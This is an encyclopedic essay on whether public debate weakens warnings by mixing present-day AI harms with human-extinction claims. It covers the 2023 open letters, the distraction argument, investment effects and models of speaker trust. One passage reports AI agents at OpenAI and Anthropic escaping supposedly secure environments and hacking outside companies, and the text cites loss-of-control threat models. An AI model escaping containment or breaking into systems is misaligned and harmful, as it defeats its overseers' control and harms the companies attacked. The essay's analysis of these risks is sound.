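# Present-day AI harms and human-extinction claims in public debate, and whether mixing them weakens both

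## The two kinds of claim and how they came to be argued together

Public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) mainly concern either harm that AI systems already cause, such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and lost jobs, or possible human extinction. Researchers, company executives, journalists and politicians often discuss the two together, and disagree about whether they should. Many commentators hold that mixing them makes each warning less credible and harder to act on. Others hold that they belong together because the same commercial pressures and weak oversight produce both dangers. The disagreement goes back at least to 2016, reached a wide public in the spring of 2023 and returned in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reports that Coxon wrote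 that AI's builders believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

A present-day harm is documentable damage caused by an AI system already in use. For example, police may arrest a man because face-recognition software wrongly matched his photograph, or someone may use an image generator to put a woman's face into a pornographic video. An essay in Scientific American lists wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography among the existing dangers of AI products, along with discrimination in housing and health care.

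An extinction claim is a claim that AI could kill all or nearly all humans, whatever date the speaker gives. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, made one in May 2023 when it published a statement about "the risk of extinction from AI". In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making an AI system's goals fit human ones), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. "Existential risk" is a wider term that covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends.

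### Time, severity and evidence

Writers on AI often sort these concerns into "near-term" and "long-term" ones. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that researchers used the two terms for four different distinctions: between current and much more advanced AI, between immediate and distant effects, between well-understood and speculative problems, and between effects of any size and extreme ones. Even a single author could mix these distinctions. Miles Brundage, in a 2017 guide to working in AI policy, defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mostly when AI is far more advanced.

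The three most important questions about a public warning are when the harm would come, how severe it would be, and how good the evidence for it is. How advanced the AI has to be also matters, but largely because it affects the timing and the evidence, since nobody can study a system that does not exist yet.

People have wrongly assumed that answering one of these questions settles the others. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in reply that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being close. Etzioni had used evidence about timing to dispute a claim about severity. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work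 on the problem in advance.

Four much-discussed risks come out differently on the three questions.

| Risk | When | Severity at worst | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Has begun in some occupations | Lost livelihoods on a large scale, not mass death | Early and mixed |
| AI-aided cyberattack | Now | Disabled power, hospitals or other critical systems | Documented attacks; future scale uncertain |
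| AI-aided bioweapons | Possibly within reach of current models | Mass death | Tests of models; real-world effect uncertain |
| Loss of control over AI | Disputed; some insiders expect it within years | Extinction | Indirect; experts disagree |

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on all four. Its findings on job loss are weaker than the usual label of "harms happening now" suggests. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the review, total employment may not fall, though demand for entry-level workers in creative professions is declining. The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger, as AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in their operations.

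Bioweapons are harder to assign to either kind of claim. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out in testing that the models would give novices meaningful help in making such weapons. This leaves open how far the practical difficulty of producing a weapon would still stop an attacker. Inside Privacy's summary of the same review notes substantial uncertainty on this point.

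In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant ones. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that some months later, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into outside companies. The break-ins are present-day harms. They are also evidence about whether developers can contain stronger systems, but they do not show that such systems would kill anyone, let alone cause human extinction.

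The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are least reliable on timing, since an extinction claim dated to 2030 is a near-term claim. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years". NDTV reported that Hubinger considered the risk from present models low and was worried about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arising from AI that improves itself. His claim is therefore about extinction in the near future, caused by systems that do not exist yet. A critic who dismisses it as "long-term" misdescribes it, and would do better to object that the evidence is thin. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe the opposite case, in which algorithms already in use might entrench inequality for generations.

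### Two texts of 2023

Hostility between people who work on present-day AI harms and people who work on extinction risk began before ChatGPT. In 2016 the scholar Kate Crawford called worries about existential risk "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Two short texts later brought the dispute into newspapers and parliaments.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, Elon Musk among the first. Its central paragraph consists of four questions: whether people should let machines flood information channels "with propaganda and untruth", whether they should automate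 away all the jobs, whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace them, and whether they should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The paragraph does not distinguish what had already begun from what might happen, or indicate how strong the evidence was for each concern.

The letter's list of supporting research began with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four objected in a reply published on 31 March through the DAIR Institute, a research organisation that Gebru had founded. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* describes the harms as "real and present" and attributes them to the acts of people and companies that deploy automated systems. It argues that regulators should require transparency and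 accountability and prevent exploitative labour practices.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 30 May called for the world to treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The organisers kept it short deliberately, and explain in the preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk* that people were discussing a broad range of AI risks and that the most severe ones were difficult to raise. The accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) adds that the world must address the harms people already feel, but the signed sentence does not mention them.

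The May statement therefore did not mix the two claims, but critics attacked it anyway. The essay in Scientific American treats it as hype that hides the real threat. So some critics object to extinction claims themselves, and separating those claims from claims about present-day harm would not remove that objection.

### Four ways of mixing the claims

Conflation means treating the two kinds of claim as the same, so that evidence, credibility or policy demands for one carry over to the other. People do this in at least four ways, and each could do separate damage.

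The simplest way to mix the two kinds of claim is to use one label for both. "Doom" now covers everything from a terrorist with an AI-designed virus to a machine that resists shutdown, as Axios noted in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and a p(doom), a person's stated probability of AI catastrophe, can refer to any of it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) notes that safety researchers use "existential" for human extinction, while ethics researchers also use it for dangers that are existential for a particular person or community. It also objects to reserving "safety" for extinction, because that implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety matter for the people it harms. Official bodies can add to the confusion. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists AI "incidents" and "hazards" together in a public monitor, which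 includes Coxon's resignation (*Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks*, 2026). The two terms do mark a difference, but readers may not notice it.

Using evidence for one claim to support the other is a more serious fault. The pause letter's opening sentence warns that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could gravely endanger humanity, and it cites research in support. But Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose paper the letter cited, had argued that AI already in use could worsen existential threats by influencing decisions about climate change or nuclear war. She told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that a citation meant only that a researcher endorsed the sentence it was attached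 to. This is a weak defense, because the sentence was about human-competitive systems and her paper was about systems already in use. She did connect present AI to extreme outcomes, but she named the mechanism, so readers can check it.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter also combined the call for a pause with requests for new regulators, audits, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm caused by AI, public money for safety research and institutions to cope with economic disruption. Several of these measures would have helped people whom AI was already harming. The pause would have done little for them directly, because it applied only to training models beyond GPT-4. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explains that it did not cover systems already on the market. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors said that they agreed with some of the recommendations, including watermarking,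 and had proposed them two years earlier. They still rejected the letter because they thought those proposals were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in Fox Business's *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

The last way is to judge a claim by the supposed motives of the people making it instead of by the evidence. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter put forward a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI". In September 2026 many people took Hubinger's warning for fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios. Bristow and colleagues also cite safety advocates who dismissed concerns about bias as arguments over status or as political "pet issues".

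A warning's effects are separate from the motives behind it. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that some people at the AI companies sincerely believe what they say, but argues that a decade of such talk has made those companies richer and more powerful. Unlike a guess about sincerity, that claim can be tested in some way.

Both subjects can still reasonably be discussed in one place. Bengio and colleagues cover labour markets and loss of control in the same volume, with separate evidence and uncertainties for each. Although its 2023 statement was narrow, the Center for AI Safety gave an open letter on near-term economic disruption its own item in a July 2026 newsletter, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks's *AISN #77*. A fair test is whether a reader could reject one of the claims and still see what supports the other, and the pause letter's four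 questions fail that test.

### Two claims, but not two camps

Press accounts in 2023 often divided the debate into two opposed camps, one of AI ethics researchers, who traditionally study fairness and accountability, and one of AI safety researchers, who study loss of control and catastrophic misuse. Bristow and colleagues argue that this picture is a caricature, but one that could become true if enough people believe it. They acknowledge some real differences. Safety researchers generally think that AI beyond human control will eventually be possible, while ethics researchers think it negligibly likely in the foreseeable future, and this explains much of the disagreement over money and urgency. Safety researchers also tend to prioritise the greatest number of people, including those not yet born, while ethics researchers tend to prioritise those who are worst off now. But both groups distrust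 the companies' commitment to responsible development, want stronger regulation and support many of the same proposals. Many people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype.

*Views on AI aren't binary* gives examples but does not count how many people hold each view. A small study of the pause letter's signatories offers it some support. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. A large majority did not share the apocalyptic vision in parts of the letter. They had signed because of concerns about misinformation, manipulation, job displacement, concentrated power or the speed of development, and hardly any of them expected a pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but still signed. This was a student project with a self-selected sample, so the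 proportions mean little. It does show that signing a letter that mixes claims is poor evidence of believing any one of them, although many readers took the signatures as evidence of belief.

Bristow and colleagues recommend testing the contested claims where possible, including the claim that the two groups compete for attention and resources. To test whether mixing weakens either kind of claim, one has to compare a mixed message with the same claims made separately, or made side by side and kept distinct. It isn't enough to find that extinction claims lower people's concern about present-day harms, because that effect might be just as large if the claims weren't mixed.

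Mixing the claims could also weaken them in different ways. Extinction claims might draw attention away from present-day harms, which is the distraction hypothesis. Doubt about one claim might spread to the other, or a combined set of demands might put off people who would have supported half of it. A claim can also lose salience, meaning that people still believe it but give it lower priority, and a poll that measures only belief would miss this change. Does mixing the two claims weaken either of them, and if so, in which of these ways?

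## The argument that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms

The distraction hypothesis could be true even if nobody confuses the two kinds of claim. A warning that mentions only extinction, such as the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, could crowd out other subjects at least as easily as one that also mentions present harms. Most people who make the argument add that AI companies gain from the distraction, and some suspect that the companies intend it.

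### The argument since 2023

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors compared warnings of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand, and wrote that the spectre of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes these passages to dispute them. According to the summary in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editors also feared that doomsday talk would feed a race between nations and let a small group of executives and technologists dominate discussion of regulation.

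*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema magazine article by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (three Canadian academics and a Google vice president), makes the fullest version of this argument. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics cannot study every danger, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. Making extinction a "global priority", the phrase in the May statement, would therefore take attention and money from AI's effects on workers, privacy, cybersecurity and biased decisions. The article compares extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which is a known threat to humanity but receives little government spending because it is improbable. It adds that policies for the two kinds of risk may sometimes conflict directly. Limits on the open release of models might help prevent an uncontrollable AI, but they could make AI systems less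 transparent and protect monopolies.

Richards and colleagues do not want research on extinction to stop, and they concede that the subject draws policymakers to AI safety. But they claim that giving priority to existential risk may impair work on known risks, while "the converse is not true". This is the weakest step in the essay, because if attention is finite, time spent on biased hiring software also takes time away from work on loss of control. The asymmetry holds only if work on present problems would also help prevent extinction, which they believe it would. They argue that a hostile AI would need weapons, automated factories or the power to manipulate people, and they expect humans to have time to intervene at each point. Someone who thinks control could fail suddenly has no reason to accept the asymmetry.

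Ryan Calo, a law professor, put more weight on the companies' interests in an essay for Undark. He thought most signatories of the May statement were sincere, but that the industry would benefit from it in two ways. First, talking about a hypothetical threat costs a company much less than correcting bias or compensating displaced workers. He expected action on extinction to consist of vague papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. Second, the statement brought publicity, because a technology that could end the human species must be important. "Doomsaying is great marketing," he wrote. He agreed that society could in theory attend to both kinds of risk, but said that in practice money and attention run out.

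The argument returned with the warnings of September 2026. Marcus complained that whenever "Doomers" announce that AI will kill everyone, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". He added that the safety research these people had funded had produced no working solution to the central problem, while the companies had acquired a dangerous concentration of power. But he also predicted in October that AI would cause deaths, and called self-regulation inadequate (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

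Branko Marcetic's Jacobin essay *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) mostly lists harms that he thinks people are forgetting. In one case, an American military analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot fabricated a claim that the ship carried components for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes had already taken off to support a boarding when officials noticed the error. Marcetic also partly blames the armed forces' trust in Maven, Palantir's targeting tool, for an attack that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls, and he describes students who let chatbots do their thinking.

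These examples make a good case that present-day harms are grave, but they are poor evidence that anyone has forgotten them. Marcetic links to reports that CNN, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* published between 15 and 22 September, during the argument about extinction. News outlets might have published more such reports without that argument, but his essay doesn't show whether they would have. The ship is also a poor example of a present harm distinct from extinction, since he stresses that a war between the United States and China could turn nuclear and threaten the species.

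Other critics make a more limited case. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper published by the European research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks seriously but argues that extreme positions on superintelligence undermine AI governance. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on urgent risks, because resources are limited, while learning to understand the existential ones. On this view, extinction should get a modest share of attention, and the dispute is about how large that share should be.

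### Whether extinction talk enriches AI companies

Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, set out the popular argument as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment;
- technology executives come to dominate policy discussions, where they ask for self-regulation;
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
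- political leaders concentrate their legislation on future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today, and the conclusion is that it does distract. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it has occurred, whether such talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They find the argument largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, but readers can check the reasoning.

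Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that extinction warnings caused the growth. Their simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the faster development that followed made more people worry. Marcus's remark about venture capitalists has the same weakness, because warnings and investment would rise together if both followed from better AI models, even if the warnings had no influence on investors.

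Warnings could still plausibly attract money. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, reasons that companies with enormous valuations need to be selling something enormously powerful, and that a technology able to cause extinction fits that description. The technology critic Paris Marx makes a similar claim about investors in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026). But Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that their themes were entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The companies evidently prefer a more cheerful message when they advertise to the public, though they may still want investors to hear a different one.

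Interviews with financial analysts give this idea some support. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026), Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said that if AI is dangerous, companies and governments have to buy AI to defend themselves, so their spending on it stops being optional. He said of the publicity around Anthropic's warnings, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow." An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Naveen Sarma of the ratings agency S&P said that investors did not ask whether a company might end civilisation. The investor Paul Kedrosky said some investors feared a backlash in which the White House would take a stake in the company and dilute their shares. These are a few opinions, and only Singh's clearly supports the idea.

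A few days later, on 14 September, AI-linked shares fell sharply in early Asian trading after the heads of leading AI companies said that development must slow to prevent threats to humanity, according to Rappler's *AI-linked Asian stocks slump after top lab CEOs call for slowing down* (2026). In New York, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD lost 3.3% and 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026), and CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq index fell 147 points. But Microsoft and some other large buyers of chips rose, as Hindustan Times' *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown* (2026) noted. This suggests that investors were reacting to the prospect of fewer chip sales. One day's trading cannot show how extinction warnings affect investment over several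 years, and Marcus was writing about venture capital, which these prices do not measure.

Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October 2026, is also hard to read as a sales pitch. It warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Facebook's filing (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Yet in a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays it down, so that Anthropic sounds as much like a normal company as possible. If Anthropic's managers believed that fear of extinction sold shares, they had a reason to say more. But companies also write risk sections to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the wording is weak evidence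 either way.

The better evidence for Marcus's claim comes from OpenAI's founding in 2015. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), recalls that fear of dangerous AI was part of the justification for starting the company as a rival to DeepMind. Its founders reasoned that if conscientious people did not build the technology, worse people would. Belief in extinction risk thus helped create one of today's leading AI companies, whether or not warnings now bring in new investors.

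Even so, enriching a company is different from distracting the public. Swoboda and colleagues point out that extra investment could pay for work on both present and future problems. It could also pay for more lobbying and more careless products, in which case extinction talk would have worsened present-day harms without drawing attention away from them. Marcus's complaint about concentrated power is largely about the effects of enriching companies, so data on public attention would neither confirm nor refute it.

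### Executives, companies and legislators

Technology executives are prominent in AI policy. On 29 September 2026 President Trump held a press briefing outside the White House with AI executives, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction made executives prominent. Large companies in other industries have long influenced policy, and tobacco and energy executives gained that influence while playing down risks. Academics, politicians and members of civil society also signed the May 2023 statement, and the warnings of September 2026 began with a researcher who had resigned.

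*Nature*'s editors also claimed that the image of an all-powerful AI weakens the case for regulation. Calo lends this some support by noting that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the statement on extinction and also threatened to leave Europe if its rules became too burdensome. But Leigh Phillips recounts in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans in September 2026 for a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced research. Although the ban is only a proposal, it shows that people who fear extinction can demand much harsher regulation than the companies would want, and it makes Calo's prediction of workshops and vague papers look dated.

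There is little evidence either way on whether companies steer discussion towards the future. Swoboda and colleagues cite Google's chief executive, who in 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company's agreements stopped staff from taking safety concerns to regulators. Neither is strong evidence that companies don't do this. A company has to respond to a scandal over its own product, and one that silences its employees may still prefer its executives to talk about the future. A proper test would be to count how often companies raise present harms and future risks when they are free to choose, for example in speeches and lobbying.

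Swoboda and colleagues observe that California's governor signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. This contradicts a general claim that politicians neglect present harms, although the example covers only one state in one year.

The first premise describes the world partly correctly, but the claim that extinction talk caused these effects is mostly unproven. The reconstruction also leaves out the argument on which Richards and colleagues rely most. Even if investors, executives, companies and legislators had all behaved exactly as before, extinction could still displace another AI problem if institutions can handle only a few at a time. Swoboda and colleagues address this only under their second premise, where they reply that attention is not always zero-sum, meaning that one subject can gain it without another losing it.

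### A smaller share can be a larger amount

People on both sides often don't distinguish between the share and the amount of attention that goes to present-day harms. The following figures are invented to illustrate the difference. The units could be newspaper articles, hours of parliamentary time or anything else countable.

| Illustrative case | Total attention to AI | Extinction's share | Left for present harms |
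|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warnings | 100 | 10% | 90 |
| After, with large growth | 150 | 30% | 105 |
| After, with small growth | 120 | 30% | 84 |
| Same period with no warnings | 140 | 10% | 126 |

In the second row, the share of attention going to present-day harms has fallen from 90% to 70%, but the amount has risen from 90 to 105. A critic who looked only at shares would conclude that attention had been drawn away from these harms, although they were getting more of it than before. In the third row, the share is the same and the amount has fallen.

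If extinction's share of attention rises from *s* to *t*, total attention must grow by a factor of at least (1 − *s*)/(1 − *t*) for present-day harms to get as much attention as before. In this example, the share rises from 10% to 30%, so the factor is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and total attention must grow by about 29%. If the share rose to 50% instead, the factor would be 0.9/0.5, and total attention would have to grow by 80%.

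The last row shows how the critics could be right even if attention to present-day harms rose. Attention to AI might have grown without extinction warnings, because the products were spreading. If it had reached 140 that way, present-day harms would have received 126, which is 21 more than the 105 they received in the second row. The distraction hypothesis therefore has to be tested against what would have happened without the warnings, since a rise over time does not refute it and a fall in share does not confirm it.

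How much total attention to AI can grow depends on whose attention it is. A newspaper can run more stories about AI and fewer about something else. But if a parliamentary committee has time for only ten hearings on AI and raises the number on extinction from one to three, the number on present-day harms falls from nine to seven. The argument from limited capacity is most convincing for legislatures, regulators and research funders with fixed budgets for AI, and much less so for the general public. Richards and colleagues also worry that AI extinction will displace climate change, pandemics and migration, which can happen even when every kind of AI problem gets more attention.

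Worries about AI may instead reinforce one another. Someone who hears that developers may lose control of their systems could become more suspicious of AI in general, and so more interested in how it affects job applicants or schoolchildren. A legislator who fears a catastrophe may create a regulator that can also act on fraud. Swoboda and colleagues think that concern about existential risk draws attention to many different dangers, because so many could contribute to it. The evidence, which they call suggestive, is largely that interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown since 2023, as measured by web searches and funding. These trends cannot rule out distraction, since interest might have grown faster without the warnings. Survey experiments avoid this problem by comparing people who have seen a warning with people who have not, and those of Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found no drop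 in concern about immediate harms.

### Price's reply to *Nature*

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, approached the question from risk management. Within weeks of the editorial, he and the historian Matthew Connelly drafted a reply, *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), which Price later developed into *Big bang, low bar*. That title is his slogan for the rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

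Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price uses commercial aviation as a crude guide. About 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year give a rate of roughly 1 in 10 million, and he thinks the acceptable risk from a technology that could end the species should be no higher. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is at least a million times higher than that rate. A flight and a decade of AI development are not really comparable units, but adjusting for that would hardly close the gap.

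Richards and colleagues had anticipated this reasoning and compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal damnation justifies believing in God. If the loss is infinite, even a minute probability outweighs everything else, and debating priorities becomes pointless. Price replies that the objection hardly applies to AI, because experts give probabilities that are far from tiny. The loss also does not have to be infinite. With eight billion people alive, a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction corresponds to 800 expected deaths and a 1% chance to 80 million, so how much priority the risk deserves depends almost entirely on which probability is closer to the truth.

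The probability of an AI catastrophe is hard to establish. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Josh Marshall objects that AI researchers have no framework for estimating it and know little about the fields in which they imagine the catastrophe arising. Price accepts that the probabilities are imprecise and contested, but thinks decision-makers have to work with expert judgment because doing nothing is also a choice. He puts the burden of proof on those who would set the risk aside, since wrongly ignoring it would do far more harm than wrongly studying it. His argument is convincing against *Nature*'s editors, who dismissed "fearmongering narratives" without, as Price says, comparable expertise on their side.

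Price's argument is less effective against the distraction hypothesis itself. He shows that extinction risk can deserve attention now even if extinction is unlikely, but giving it that attention could still take attention away from people whom AI is already harming. His argument also doesn't establish how much money or time is appropriate. That depends on whether further work would reduce the risk, and Marcus doubts that such work has done so to date. Price does address the trade-off briefly. He recommends that one community study both kinds of risk, partly because decisions made now may limit later choices, and he regards the polarisation between the two sides as itself an unnecessary distraction.

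### What would confirm or refute the hypothesis

If the hypothesis is right, people or institutions do less about present-day harms when extinction warnings increase than they otherwise would have. To confirm it, researchers would need to find, for example, that regulators opened fewer discrimination cases or that foundations gave less grant money to work on bias. The drop should be larger at institutions that took up extinction risk than at similar ones that did not. Minutes or budgets showing that officials dropped work on present harms to make room for work on extinction would be stronger evidence still. If, across several such comparisons, the institutions that took up extinction risk kept up or increased their work on present harms as much as the others did, that would count heavily against the hypothesis.

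September 2026 is a difficult month for testing whether extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms, because that month's warnings came shortly after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. Any change in coverage or policy could be a response to the break-in. A warning that came without a new product or incident would be a better test.

Researchers would also have to study the public and institutions separately. A voter can worry about both deepfakes and extinction, while a committee that can hold only ten hearings has to choose between topics, so experiments on individuals may miss distraction that occurs in institutions. Researchers should test warnings that combine extinction with present harms separately from warnings about extinction alone, since mentioning the people whom AI is already harming might make a warning less distracting.

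## The argument that mixing the claims costs both of them credibility

Even if extinction warnings drew no attention from present-day harms, they could make people less willing to believe in those harms. Someone who finds talk of human extinction absurd may stop trusting the speaker on wrongful arrests. Someone who regards complaints about biased software as partisan may dismiss an extinction warning from the same person. Each claim would then lose people it might have persuaded on its own.

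These listeners could all be rational. People who cannot check a claim have to judge it partly by who makes it, and they judge that person partly by the person's other claims.

### How a warning changes trust in the speaker

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows how this could work. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 0.7 chance that a certain researcher is a reliable source. The listener also believes that reliable sources issue extinction warnings with probability 0.2 and unreliable ones with probability 0.6. When the researcher issues such a warning, the chance that she is reliable falls to

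(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.14 / 0.32 ≈ 0.44.

She then says that a company's hiring software rejects qualified women. Suppose that a reliable source's other claims are true 90% of the time and an unreliable source's are true 50% of the time. If she had said this before the warning, the listener's confidence in her claim would have been 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. Because the listener now trusts her less, the same calculation gives about 0.68, although nothing about the hiring software has changed.

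The result depends on who the listener thinks issues such warnings. Swapping 0.2 and 0.6 makes the warning raise confidence instead.

| Listener's view (illustrative) | Chance that a reliable source warns | Chance that an unreliable source warns | Trust afterwards | Confidence in other claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly unreliable people warn of extinction | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Both kinds are equally likely to | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
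| Mostly reliable people do | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Listeners who find extinction absurd will usually be in the top row. But a listener can think extinction very unlikely and still be in the bottom row, just as someone might trust an engineer more for reporting a small chance that a bridge will collapse.

Real audiences do seem to differ this much. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) describes a talk by Paris Marx where the audience laughed when Wennerberg asked why activists worried about extinction had so little to do with people protesting against data centres. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a March 2026 event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60%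 raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The attendees had chosen to come, and the survey measured their belief in the risk, not their trust in the speakers.

Evidence that listeners can check makes trust in the speaker matter less. Suppose the listener finds a court record supporting the claim about hiring software, and such a record is nine times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. Confidence in the claim then rises to about 0.97 without the extinction warning and 0.95 with it, so the warning lowers confidence by two points instead of ten. Researchers who document present-day harms can protect themselves this way. People who warn of extinction have no comparable record to show, so a loss of trust hurts them more.

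The calculation is the same whether or not the two claims appear in one document. Publishing them separately doesn't help a researcher's credibility with a listener who knows she made both. Mixing them in one message does damage because it ensures that people hear both from the same person. Having different people make the two claims would avoid this better than having one person write two reports.

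### Experiments on trust

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people revise their trust like this. In one experiment, 131 people rated the reliability of fictional speakers from 0 to 10, then learned what each speaker said and rated them again. For example, a nurse might recommend drinking plenty of fluids for a severe cough or, surprisingly, taking valium. Surprising claims lowered the speakers' ratings by about 1.1 points, and expected ones raised them by about half a point. In a repeat with 79 different people, expected claims had the same effect, but the result for surprising claims was inconclusive.

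A larger experiment, with 416 people, was closer to the AI case. Participants read that the nurse had recommended either valium or drinks, and then that he had praised an unfamiliar heart medicine. They were never asked about his reliability. They rated claims 0.64 points out of 10 less convincing after a surprising statement than after an expected one. So doubt can spread from one claim to another even when nobody brings up trust. The effect was modest, though, and the speakers were strangers who gave no reasons for their claims, while a researcher who warns of extinction usually has a known career and gives reasons.

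Doubt may spread less between different sources. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* reports experiments in which false items on a page of search results did not make people trust the accurate items less. A banner questioning the sources' reputation lowered that trust by about a quarter of a point. A newspaper may therefore do little harm to the credibility of a report on hiring software by printing it next to someone else's extinction warning. Critics could do more harm by telling readers not to trust people who talk about AI risk.

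### From ordinary complaints to extinction

Doubt could also spread in the opposite direction, by the same mechanism as in the calculation above. A conservative voter who associates talk of algorithmic bias with the left may hear an extinction warning from the same speaker as one more partisan complaint.

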